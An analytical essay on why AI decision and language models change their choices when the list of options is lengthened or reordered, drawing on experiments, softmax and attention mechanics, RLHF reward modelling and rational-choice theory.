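The shift grows as the menu gets longer. In a second experiment, Rajput and colleagues kept each case and its two main labels fixed and lengthened the menu to as many as 255 options, the maximum for a Choice question according to PromptQL's *How Can Jev Help Prioritize Product Feedback?*. They added only unrelated labels in one version, and in the other they used the dataset's own labels first, then unrelated ones when those ran out. The table reports shifts for 283 contested cases and accuracy for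 all 1,000.

| Options on the menu | Shift, unrelated labels | Shift, related labels first | Accuracy, unrelated (percent) | Accuracy, related first (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4 | 83.9 |

A shift of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.86 or 0.46. The squared shift grew steadily each time the menu doubled in length, with no sign of levelling off.

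The shift still grows more slowly than it would if the labels had separate effects. If each of the 253 added labels moved the log-odds by an independent 0.2, the total would be about 3.2 (0.2 × √253), three times the measured figure. All of these shifts are relative to the menu of two, so they do not show the effect of adding an eleventh option to a menu of ten, which is probably closer to what most companies do.

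Unrelated labels interfered more than plausible alternatives, contrary to what one might expect. At 255 options, the unrelated labels shifted the odds against the right answer by 0.31 on average and together received 6.8 percent of the probability.

The extra text in the request does not explain the shift. When Rajput and colleagues sent the original two-option menu with up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions about the same case, the average probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.0006. It stayed equally steady when they added a question about one of the two labels, or gave the question an identifier that hinted at the answer. TypeSafe's statement that Jev evaluates questions independently held up in all nine tests, but the options within a question clearly affect one another.

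### Jev against two other models

Rajput and colleagues ran the same cases through two small models on their own hardware. Kev-4B is a decision model that scores each option independently and then scales the scores to add up to 1. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model. Its prompt contained the whole list of options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option's name.

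| | Kev-4B | Jev 1.13 | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added label | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Shift of the right answer against rival and clone together | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 options (percent) | 74.7 | 72.9 | 54.9 |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated labels (percent) | 57.8 | 62.7 | 49.7 |

Kev's odds barely changed, as expected from its independent scoring, but this stability had drawbacks. Adding a clone of the rival lowered the right answer's probability nearly as much as Luce's rule predicts. Kev also lost more accuracy than Jev on long menus, probably because a longer menu contains more wrong labels that Kev might score above the right one. Rajput and colleagues instead attribute the loss to every wrong label getting its own share of the probability, but this dilution alone cannot cause errors, because the right label's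 reduced probability can still be the highest.

The accuracy figures slightly favour Kev and Qwen, because the researchers chose cases that Jev was uncertain about. Qwen is also a poor proxy for generative models, because it was not trained to follow instructions and, with two options, was right only slightly more often than chance.

The index that Buchanan and Foster used for investment portfolios allows another rough comparison. By their formula, Jev's shift of 0.20 to 0.23 after an unrelated label corresponds to a score of about 0.89, and only one of their twelve generative models scored higher. This is suggestive at best, because the tasks are very different and Jev's figure covers only contested cases.

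When the set of options changes, a decision model can be far more stable than a generative one, as Kev was. Jev was more stable than the one generative model tested on the same cases, but not stable enough for a company to reuse a threshold from one menu on another. Rajput and colleagues tested a single version of Jev on short texts with one right label each, and gave the options names but no descriptions.

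### The same menu in another order

Decision models show no such advantage when only the order of the options changes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint from October, tested two versions of Jev, twelve reproductions of it and six generative models on 1,700 exam questions. Other developers built the reproductions to return probabilities in the same way as Jev. The exam questions included 1,200 on graduate-level subjects and 500 from law exams. Each question appeared with its answer options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders.

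Jev's accuracy stayed near 50 percent in all eight orders, varying by less than two points. But the number of questions Jev 1.13 had answered wrongly at least once rose from 845 after the first order to 1,076 after all eight. For Jev 1.14, it rose from 840 to 1,079.

Accuracy can stay flat even when many answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 went from right to wrong on 113 questions and from wrong to right on 120. The net gain of 7 questions raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Another 176 answers moved from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy. In total, 409 answers changed, or 24 percent.

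Because the count of failures is cumulative, a model that sometimes varies its answers would add to it even if the order stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore also sent each question eight times in its original order. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that later turned wrong at least once.

| Model | Same order eight times | Eight requests in different orders |
|---|---|---|
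| Jev 1.13 | 9.2 | 27.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 (best reproduction) | 0 | 23.2 |
| Other eleven reproductions | 0–1.3 | 30.0–64.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1 | 48.0 |

For Jev 1.13, repetition alone would have added about 79 failed questions, so roughly two thirds of the 231 additional failures appear only when the order changes. The generative models in the last two rows lost more correct answers than Jev, but they lost most of them even when the order stayed the same.

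The other four generative models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all lost fewer correct answers than Jev when the order changed. To rule out the possibility that their correct answers were to easier questions, Song and colleagues compared the models on the 487 questions that Jev and all six generative models had answered correctly in the original order. Jev answered about 85 percent of these correctly in all eight orders, compared with 98 percent for GPT-6.1-sol and between 93 and 98 percent for the other three.

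This comparison does not isolate the effect of being a decision model, because the models also differ in size and training. In addition, the researchers asked the generative models for a low level of reasoning, whereas Jev does not reason in text. Each option also kept its identifier when it moved, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of out-of-sequence identifiers.

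Almeida's claim that similar inputs get similar answers therefore holds better for identical inputs than for reordered ones. When the order was fixed, both versions of Jev gave the same answer in all eight runs more often than any of the generative models, though Gemini came close. The reproductions did so even more often, 92 to 100 percent of the time, but most of them lost more correct answers than Jev after reordering. Deployers will learn very little about a decision model's sensitivity to order by sending it the same request twice.

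Jev lost far more of its initially correct answers when the questions were harder. On the hardest graduate-level questions, it lost more than half of them. On a separate set of 300 questions, where its accuracy was about 86 percent, it lost 9 to 10 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent when the order was fixed. TypeSafe did not build Jev for exam questions. The company warns that Jev 1.13 loses accuracy on questions that take several steps of inference, according to *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* by Tech Trenches.

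Jev looked less sensitive to order in simple classification. Rajput and colleagues found that, with two labels, putting an option first changed its average probability by less than 0.01. But a small average can hide larger effects in opposite directions. It would do so for the CVs in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where the bias reversed with the candidates' quality.

On the law questions, Jev changed its answer at least once on about 21 percent of those with four options and on 68 to 74 percent of those with 32. These groups contain different questions, so the comparison does not show whether adding options makes order effects worse. The questions with 32 options may be harder, and a model that is guessing has more wrong answers to move between. Across all the questions with four to ten options, Song and colleagues found no steady increase in order effects as the number of options grew.

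## Why does the list of options change the judgement?

A generative model computes its score for each option from the whole prompt. Adding an option changes that prompt, so the model may score the other options differently even though their wording stays the same.

Take the job applicant again, and suppose the model answers with one letter. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates these states through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism known as attention lets a token's state take in information from other tokens, including those that spell out "auto-reject". From the state of the last token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's notation,

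$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{e^{u_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where x is the whole prompt, $u_i(x)$ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature. The sum covers the model's entire vocabulary, so some probability can go to tokens that name no option (about a quarter of it, in the case of Llama 3.1 70B). As under Luce's rule, the sum cancels in the ratio of P(A) to P(B), leaving $e^{(u_A(x) - u_B(x))/\tau}$.

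Within one prompt, the odds of A against B depend only on the scores of A and B. If a developer leaves C in the prompt but blocks the model from answering "C", C's probability is redistributed to the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the odds stay the same. Deleting C from the prompt changes x, and the formula doesn't constrain how the scores change with x, so the odds can change. Softmax therefore guarantees the odds version of IIA only when the prompt text stays the same.

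### Why flips gather near indifference

The table shows two cases in which adding C lowers A's lead over B by 0.6. The temperature is 1, and C always scores −2.5.

| | Scores of A and B without C | A's lead | Scores of A and B with C | A's lead | Probability of A (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 2.0 and 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 and 1.7 | −0.2 | 60, then 45 |
| Clear case | 4.0 and 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 and 1.1 | 2.4 | 95, then 91 |

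The odds of A against B fall by 45 percent in both the close and the clear case, but at temperature 0 the model would switch from A to B only in the close one. C receives less than 1 percent of the probability, so almost all the probability A loses in the close case goes to B.

An added option flips the model's choice only if it shifts the lead against the preferred option by more than the size of the lead. Suppose leads are spread evenly between −4 and 4, and an added option moves each by 0.6, equally often in either direction. The choice then flips in 7.5 percent of cases. If the leads range only from −1 to 1, it flips in 30 percent, although the model is equally sensitive to the menu in both cases.

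The shift may be larger in some cases than in others. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines choices between premium and standard versions of products, with prompt cues that suggest buying either for pleasure or for practical use. The cues had the most influence on products that didn't clearly fit either purpose, and they moved the scores themselves more when the choice was ambiguous. These cues change the surrounding text, not the menu, but if added options work the same way, close choices are more likely to change because the lead is smaller and the shift is larger.

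### How one option could reach another's score

Most generative models use causal attention, in which a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) sets out the consequences formally. If option C comes last and the text before it is identical, the hidden states of A and B are exactly what they would be without C. C can affect the choice only through the tokens that follow it, including the last one, from which the model computes its scores. If C comes first, it can also change the hidden states of A and B.

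The same paper gives evidence that the options' hidden states affect the answer. When the options come before the passage they refer to, their hidden states cannot reflect the passage. Replacing these states with ones from a prompt that put the passage first raised accuracy by 6 points.

Other researchers have traced how a model goes from reading the options to answering with a letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) finds that, in most of the models it examines, the information about an option is held at the line break after it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies a few attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that read which option is at each of these positions and write a matching signal into the last token's state. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides the process into two stages, first choosing an option and then finding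 its letter.

This work explains how a model answers from a fixed list, but how an added option changes the scores of the other two is still conjecture. One possibility is that the options compete for attention, because each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and raises their scores in proportion. If adding C reduces every other weight by a fifth, A falls to 0.4 and B to 0.24, so A's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. This effect alone could not flip the choice. For a flip, C would also have to change what the head responds to, or some other part of the model would have to favour B.

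The measurements on Jev only partly fit this idea. Rajput and colleagues found that unrelated labels moved the odds towards the right answer by 0.06 on a menu of four, but away from it by 0.04 on a menu of 16 and by 0.32 on a menu of 128. The results for long menus are consistent with a shrinking lead, since the right answer was usually ahead. The results for short menus are not, because a single unrelated or random label moved the odds towards the right answer only where it already led, which increased its lead.

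### Scoring each option separately

A model avoids menu-dependence if it scores each option without the others in its input. Adding a third option, C, then changes only the softmax denominator, which A and B share, so the odds of A against B stay the same.

Li and Chen (2026) argue in *JevCascade* that, roughly speaking, decision models use a separate component to score each label from a shared representation of the case, and that changing the menu only changes which scores the software reads. One run on the complete list should therefore reveal the model's stable ranking of the labels for that case, and so its choice from any shorter list. If the model gives A 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25, it should choose B once A is removed. Li and Chen call this property readout stability.

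They tested the idea on 91 menu changes, using six families of openly available decision models, sixteen datasets and menus of two to 30 options. For each change, they predicted the model's accuracy from its run on the complete list and then measured it. On their main grid of models and datasets, the predictions were within 4.2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, apart from one error of 5.2 points on an alphabetical menu of eight. Assuming that accuracy would not change gave an error of 18 points, so the method predicted large effects well.

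The errors for two generative models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ranged from 1.6 to 15.8 points, and the larger model did worse. Li and Chen attribute these errors to the menu being part of the text that a generative model reads. But they predicted each model's results on one random menu of 15 from its results on another, not from the complete list, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of model.

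Random menus are also an easy test of stability because they remove most of the close rivals, so the model has little chance to flip between two close options. If 14 of the 149 wrong labels stay on the menu, any particular rival has only a 9 percent chance of being among them. A menu made of the labels the model rated highest keeps the close rivals. The table shows how far predicted accuracy was above (+) or below (−) measured accuracy, in percentage points.

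| Model | 15 random labels | Model's own top 15 | Model's own top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Tiny-Jev | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| decider-2B | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| decider-0.8B | −0.8 | −3.4 | −2.8 |
| this-that | +0.6 | −0.4 | −8.2 |
| Mica-4B | +2.2 | +8.2 | +5.2 |
| kev-0.8B | +0.5 | +6.8 | +9.8 |

Several of these errors exceed the headline figure of 4.2. As in the worked example, the errors are largest on menus with many close rivals. Li and Chen also found that their errors correlated strongly with the probability of the closest rival (0.75) and only weakly with the number of labels (0.14).

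When kev-0.8B chose from its own top 15 labels instead of all 150, at least 34 of its 500 answers changed, because its accuracy on the test messages fell from 69.0 to 62.2 percent. The model's first choice is always among its top 15, so removing the other 135 labels should not change any answers if its ranking is stable. Position may have caused some of the changes, because moving the right label to the top of the shorter menu cut accuracy further, to 42.6 percent. But if the model scored each label separately, neither the other labels nor their order could affect its answers.

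The 4-billion-parameter version of kev had an error of 5.4 points on the same kind of menu. Yet its odds barely moved when Rajput and colleagues added a third label to a menu of two. The two teams may have run it differently, or its scores may be independent only on very short menus. Of the seven models in the table, Open-Jev-2B comes closest to what separate scoring predicts.

### Predicting the ranking and predicting the probabilities

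Li and Chen report that the ranking on the complete list predicted accuracy to within 1.33 points on average, while the probabilities were off by 21 points. They conclude that changing the menu changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

The 21-point error does not show that the odds moved. Li and Chen calculated it by using the average probability of the right label as a forecast of accuracy, which works only for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on 60 tickets. On another 40, it gives the right label 0.45 and a rival 0.55. The average probability of the right label is 0.75, but the model is right only 60 percent of the time, so the forecast is 15 points too high even if no probability changes. The ranking gives the correct figure because accuracy depends only on which label is most probable.

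Rankings should still be more stable than probabilities, because a shift changes the first choice only if it exceeds that choice's lead. Accuracy is even more stable, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. A forecast of accuracy can therefore be right even when many individual choices change.

For the same reason, Li and Chen's results do not contradict the finding that Jev's odds move. Adding one label shifted Jev's odds but barely changed its accuracy, so a forecast based on its ranking would probably have looked excellent.

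Jev may not score each option separately. Li and Chen tested similar open models, not Jev, whose architecture TypeSafe has not published. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev encodes the options jointly, so that each score depends on the rest of the list. They found that adding labels with almost no probability shifted the odds between other options, which softmax alone cannot do. The shifts were at least as large when the researchers replaced the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original text into a description, so the names alone do not explain them. When the researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each option, added options barely affected the ratio between two options' scores. They note that they inferred joint encoding from Jev's behaviour and did not test the mechanism.

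An outside analysis is consistent with this explanation. According to *Bongard* (2026), Hume inferred from the behaviour of Jev's interface that Jev has a decoder-only design, as most generative models do, and reuses its computations for text that several requests share. With causal attention, an option could affect the hidden states only of the options listed after it. That would fit the finding that the clone of the rival moved the odds further when it came first than when it came last. However, unrelated labels did not have a larger effect when they came first, and an outsider's guess about the architecture is weak support for any explanation.

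### Could training be the cause?

Many developers train their language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick their favourite from several responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any single response. The developer then tunes the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model is usually based on Luce's rule, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF and IIA* how that can go wrong.

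Their example is a version of the red bus/blue bus problem, with three responses that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 50 percent and split the cat lovers between "cat" and "feline". A reward model that scores all three equally predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time.

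The mistake matters when the reward model learns from menus that contain near-copies. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 percent another, and everyone chooses from two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses get 30 percent of the choices each, and the third gets 40 percent. A reward model that follows Luce's rule would score the third response highest, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. The developer would then tune the language model towards the kind of response that most people like less.

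Xu and colleagues produced this failure with a real reward model, using responses to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for human judges and chose GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's about 70 percent of the time. When the reward model learned from pairs, it predicted the preferred response in about 70 percent of tests. When each training menu had three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher. If three GPT-4 responses split 70 percent of the choices, each gets about 23 percent, less than the 30 percent that goes to the single GPT-3.5 response.

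This convincingly explains how training can teach a model the wrong preferences, but it does not explain menu-dependence when the model is in use. The reward model reads one response at a time, so its scores cannot depend on what else is available. Its scores are wrong because it assumes that the odds of people choosing one response over another stay the same whatever else is offered, and people's choices do not follow that rule. The tuned language model might therefore write less popular answers, but the argument does not imply that it would reverse its choice between "hold" and "phone screen" when "auto-reject" is added. Xu and colleagues also note that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common form of RLHF, which uses comparisons between pairs of responses.

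### Imitation and mixed rankings

A model might instead have learned human context effects from its training text, which contains many descriptions of people comparing products, candidates and plans. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives this some support. It separates the effects of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, from those of later training data and random variation between training runs, and finds that pretraining was the main source of the cognitive biases it measured. This is compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion about instruction tuning if later training brings out tendencies the model already has.

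A bias that begins in pretraining may be copied from human behaviour, or it may come from how pretraining shapes the model's attention. Imitation is most plausible when the effect runs in the same direction as it does in people. For example, inferior job candidates made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favour the candidate they resembled, as they do with human judges. Imitation is a poor explanation for why an unrelated news topic shifted Jev's odds between two banking labels, since no familiar human bias predicts that.

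Another possible explanation is that some models may choose using a mixture of rankings, since their pairwise choices fit several rankings better than one. Like the urn of rankings, a fixed mixture can shift the odds between two options when a third is added, as in the example of the dog and cat lovers when "feline" appears. But a fixed mixture always satisfies regularity, so it cannot explain the attraction effects in the hiring experiments, which violated it.

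A model that answers with a single letter also probably doesn't pick one of its rankings first, because the only random step comes after it has computed all its scores. A mixture of rankings can therefore describe the resulting probabilities but not the process behind them. If a model writes out its reasoning first, an early random choice of words could commit it to one set of priorities for the rest of the answer, because each word it samples becomes part of the text it reads next. Researchers could test this conjecture by fixing the first sentence of the reasoning and checking whether the model's choices across menus then fit a single ranking.

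## When is it reasonable for a choice to change with the menu?

Sometimes a sensible person would make a flip that looks like a mistake. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known example in 1957, and *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells it. A restaurant offers steak or fish, and a diner orders fish. The waiter then says the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. The diner wants neither new dish. They ordered fish because a mediocre kitchen can't cook steak properly, but in their experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

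Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the diner values a well-cooked steak at 10, a ruined one at 0, and fish at 6 in any restaurant. Steak is then the better order if the chance of a good kitchen is above 60 percent. The diner starts at 50 percent and believes that 60 percent of good restaurants serve snails, but only 10 percent of poor ones. If snails are on the menu, Bayes' rule gives

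$$P(\text{good kitchen} \mid \text{snails}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86.$$

| What the diner sees | Chance of a good kitchen (percent) | Expected value of steak | Value of fish | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A menu without snails | 31 | 3.1 | 6 | Fish |
| A menu with snails | 86 | 8.6 | 6 | Steak |
| A menu that someone drew at random, with or without snails | 50 | 5.0 | 6 | Fish |

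The diner's tastes are the same in every row. In the last row, good and poor restaurants are equally likely to serve snails, so the diner learns nothing about the restaurant from seeing them on the menu and has no reason to switch.

### Aims that refer to the menu

The economist Amartya Sen also uses a different kind of example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest at a party would like an apple but takes a pear, because only one apple is on the tray and taking the last one is rude. If the host adds a second apple, the guest will take an apple.

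The guest has learned nothing new about the first apple, but the other items on the tray have changed whether taking it would be rude. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion, and they call the restaurant example a case of menu-dependent information. Unlike the diner's aim of getting a good steak, the guest's aim can't be stated without mentioning the menu.

Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of this kind. An arbitrator chooses a settlement that gives each of two parties less than its best available outcome. Some other outcomes then become unavailable, which makes that settlement the best one party can get. The arbitrator switches to a different settlement that was available all along, so that both parties still give something up.

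Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree. They explain that a flip means the tester's descriptions of the options omit something the chooser cares about, the chooser is inconsistent, or both, and the choices alone do not show which. An outside observer can never be certain that the choices are incoherent, because the chooser may have concerns that the tester hasn't thought of.

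I think this is less of a problem for a deployed model than for a person. A company that uses a model to screen applicants decides what the model should base its choices on and writes that into the instructions. If the model switches from one applicant to another because of something else, its choices may well be coherent, but they serve an aim nobody gave it.

### Learning from a product range

The compromise effect may have an explanation like the one for the restaurant. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* attributes this idea to Wernerfelt (1995) and to Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997). Suppose a shopper has never bought a tent and doesn't know how much quality is worth paying for, but expects to need about as much as the average customer. If the shop sells tents at £100 and £200, the average customer could be buying either. If it also sells one at £400, some customers presumably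 want a better tent than the £200 one, so £200 becomes a more plausible guess for the average. A shopper who then switches from the £100 tent to the £200 one is relying on the shop's knowledge of its customers.

In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) identifies conditions under which the compromise effect arises in a market equilibrium because consumers rationally learn from the products on offer. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini, Wathieu and Iyengar found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the product range was crowded. They argue that people take a crowded range as a sign that other customers care about the differences between the products.

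In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer estimated how much inference contributes to these effects. They measured where people thought the available products stood on a scale of price and quality, then calculated the effect that these beliefs alone would produce. This was about two thirds of the average effect for the products they used, leaving about a third that inference does not explain.

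The reliability of these inferences depends on how the menu was produced. PrefGraph draws its menus from the same five actions for every case in a task, so the presence of "auto-reject" gives no information about the applicant. GPT-4o-mini might still have guessed that an employer who offers this action has high standards and rejects many people. That guess would be wrong but understandable, and there is no evidence that the model made it.

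### Fixed limits on what is acceptable

In severe moderation cases, GPT-4o-mini occasionally refuses every mild action it is offered. PrefGraph's SARP test counts these refusals as violations because a stable ranking of the five actions would always have a highest option on any menu, and so could never produce a refusal. PrefGraph describes the refusals as better understood as a hard constraint.

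Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, study choosers who are free to pick nothing. In one example, a diner with a chocolate allergy skips dessert when the restaurant has only chocolate cake. In their diagrams, an option like the cake has an arrow pointing to itself, which means the chooser will not pick it from any menu.

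A tester could get the same result by treating "none of these" as an option on every menu. For a severe post, the model's ranking might be:

1. suspend the user
2. remove the post
3. hide the post
4. none of these
5. issue a warning
6. approve the post

With this ranking, the model refuses only when its choice is between a warning and approval. A refusal on that one pair, out of ten, is enough to fail the whole combination of case and instructions. Nine of the 50 moderation combinations failed, and PrefGraph does not report how many of those nine involved a refusal.

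If the limit is fixed, the model should never issue a warning for the same post when shown a different menu, and it should never refuse a menu that includes an acceptable action. Alcantud and colleagues retell a story in which the economist Thomas Schelling breaks the second rule. He wanted to buy an encyclopedia but found two attractive ones, had trouble choosing, and bought neither, though he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one available. If a model refused in this way, its choice would depend on the menu, and a fixed limit would not explain it.

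Some limits do vary with the menu, like the rule about the last apple. Bossert and Suzumura, whose work Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, treat such a norm as removing the forbidden options before the choice begins. If g(A) is the set of options that the norm forbids on menu A, and C(A) is the choice from that menu, then

$$A \setminus g(A) = B \setminus g(B) \;\Rightarrow\; C(A) = C(B).$$

If a rule leaves the same permitted options on two menus, the model must make the same choice from both. Suppose a rule had forbidden GPT-4o-mini to auto-reject the job applicant from the opening example. Both menus would then have left "hold" and "phone screen", so the rule could not justify the model's change of choice.

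Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but leave the last pear. Similarly, a model might follow an instruction in some choices but not others if the instruction states a preference instead of a prohibition.

### Describing the options differently

Another defense of the job-screening flip is that "hold" was not the same action on both menus. When the only alternative is a phone screen, "hold" is the harshest action available and could amount to a rejection. When "auto-reject" is also listed, "hold" more clearly means keeping the applicant under consideration. If holding an applicant when rejection is possible counts as a different action from holding one when it isn't, the two answers don't conflict.

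The same move can remove any contradiction. If the description of every option includes the whole menu it came from, no option appears on two menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that it is then logically impossible for two choices to conflict. Even a model that picked at random would therefore pass a test of consistency.

Their own method separates two occurrences of an option only if they differ in a feature that the chooser's aims refer to. For the party guest, the only distinction is whether an apple is the last one. A guest who takes an apple when there are two should therefore also take one when there are twelve, other things being equal. Likewise, if the possibility of rejection explains the job-screening flip, adding "fast-track" to "hold" and "phone screen" should not move the choice from phone screen to hold. These predictions can fail, so the test still rules some choices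 out. But the tester has to name the relevant feature before seeing the results, because they can nearly always find one afterwards.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for a limit that requires no knowledge of the chooser's aims. They allow the chooser to have several rankings and to use different ones for different menus. Chance plays no part in which ranking applies, unlike in the urn model. Enough rankings can explain any set of choices, so they look for the smallest number that can, since an explanation is more meaningful when it needs fewer rankings.

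| How the chooser decides | Rankings needed for N options | For 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they are not | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the best candidate from the field with the most applicants | The number of fields | 5, if there are five fields |
| Always takes the second-best option | log₂ N, rounded up | 7 |
| Always takes the middle option (menus of odd size only) | More than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 | 41 to 91 |
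| Follows almost any arbitrary pattern, when N is large | N − 1 | 99 |

A low count of rankings means little when there are few options, because N − 1 rankings can explain any choices among N options. Two rankings can explain any choices among three dishes, and four can explain any choices among PrefGraph's five actions. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the restaurant story is convincing because one simple fact determines which ranking the diner uses.

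Counting rankings can also make a simple rule look arbitrary. "Take the middle option" is roughly what a strong compromise effect would look like, but explaining it requires many rankings. Kalai and colleagues accept that their approach is crude and that a model of the choice should include the chooser's motives when they are known.

### Telling a reason from a distortion

An added option gives a reason to change the choice only if it provides information about the case or if one of the chooser's aims refers to it. Many of the effects found in language models meet neither condition. A news topic on a list of banking intents provides no information about a customer's message, but it shifted Jev's odds. When Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-4 as a recruiter, they listed every applicant's qualifications and stated that the two kinds of qualification mattered equally, so an inferior third applicant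 provided no information about the first two.

A change made for a good reason should also survive rewording. If the diner switched to steak on seeing "snails" but not on seeing "escargots", the quality of the kitchen would be a poor explanation. But surviving rewording is only weak evidence of a good reason, because distortions can survive it too. Buchanan and Foster's useless portfolio, for example, still shifted the odds when they reworded the question.

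A more direct check is to tell the model that the menu was drawn at random. If the effect depends on information the model gets from the menu, it should disappear, as in the last row of the restaurant table. PrefGraph reports no such condition, and I have not found an experiment on a language model that includes one.

It would be easy to test whether a model draws inferences from the menu. One version of the prompt could leave the menu's origin unexplained, another could state that a computer drew the options at random, and a third could state that someone who had read the case chose them. If the model does draw such inferences, the menu's effect on its choice should disappear in the second version and probably grow in the third.

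An effect of the same size in all three would suggest a distortion, but the model might also have ignored the sentence about where the menu came from. This is a real possibility, since the models Valkanova and Yordanov tested often changed their choices when candidates without the required work permit were added. The check also wouldn't work for a case like Sen's guest, who would leave the last apple even if the tray had been filled at random. In such cases, the tester has to ask whether the instructions give the model an aim that refers to the other options.

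### Consistent and wrong

A model's choices can be consistent without being good. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish structural rationality, which is whether choices fit together given the chooser's goals, from goal rationality, which is whether the goals are reasonable. For example, someone whose goal was to torture as many animals as possible could make perfectly consistent choices in pursuing it.

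Inconsistency does reveal some errors. If one ranking of the actions is correct for a given case, at least one of the two answers in a flip must be wrong. More generally, the number of wrong answers is at least the smallest number of answers that must be removed to eliminate every cycle. In PrefGraph's test on Python packages, 57 of 60 answers were consistent, so if there were a single correct ranking, at least three answers would be wrong.

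A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. One of PrefGraph's purchasing cases is a request for $150 of standard office supplies, with a monthly budget of $500 and every item approved in advance. GPT-4o-mini sensibly preferred to approve the request, and all 15 of its answers fitted one ranking. A model that ranked the five actions in the reverse of the correct order would also pass this consistency test, but all 15 of its answers would be wrong.

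## Can whoever writes the menu steer the decision?

If adding an option can change a model's choice for no good reason, whoever controls the list has some control over the decision. Parties other than the company that runs the model often help shape the list.

For office tasks, a developer usually writes the permitted actions, such as "hold" and "auto-reject". When the options are products, documents or people, a search step normally picks them, because there are too many to put in one prompt. Amazon's Shop Direct service alone includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*). Sellers and applicants decide what to submit to that search.

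| Who | Changes to the set of options | Changes to order or description |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Adds or removes an action | Renames an action or rewrites the instructions |
| Platform or search step | Retrieves some candidates and not others | Ranks them or labels one as sponsored |
| Seller or applicant | Submits a second product or application | Rewrites a product page or CV |
| Seller's software agent | Lists more versions of a product | Edits descriptions automatically |

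Only the middle column can cause menu-dependence. Sellers were changing the set of options long before AI shoppers existed. Guo and colleagues retell how the retailer Williams-Sonoma began selling a larger, more expensive bread maker. Sales of its existing model rose, although that model's price and quality had not changed.

Many changes to the menu are accidental, since the options shown depend on the search method even if nobody intends to promote one of them. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that recruiters may search broadly to avoid missing anyone relevant, which also brings in inferior candidates who can act as decoys. ProMarket reports that conversational AI on shopping sites directs people towards established brands, whereas traditional search tends to favour best sellers.

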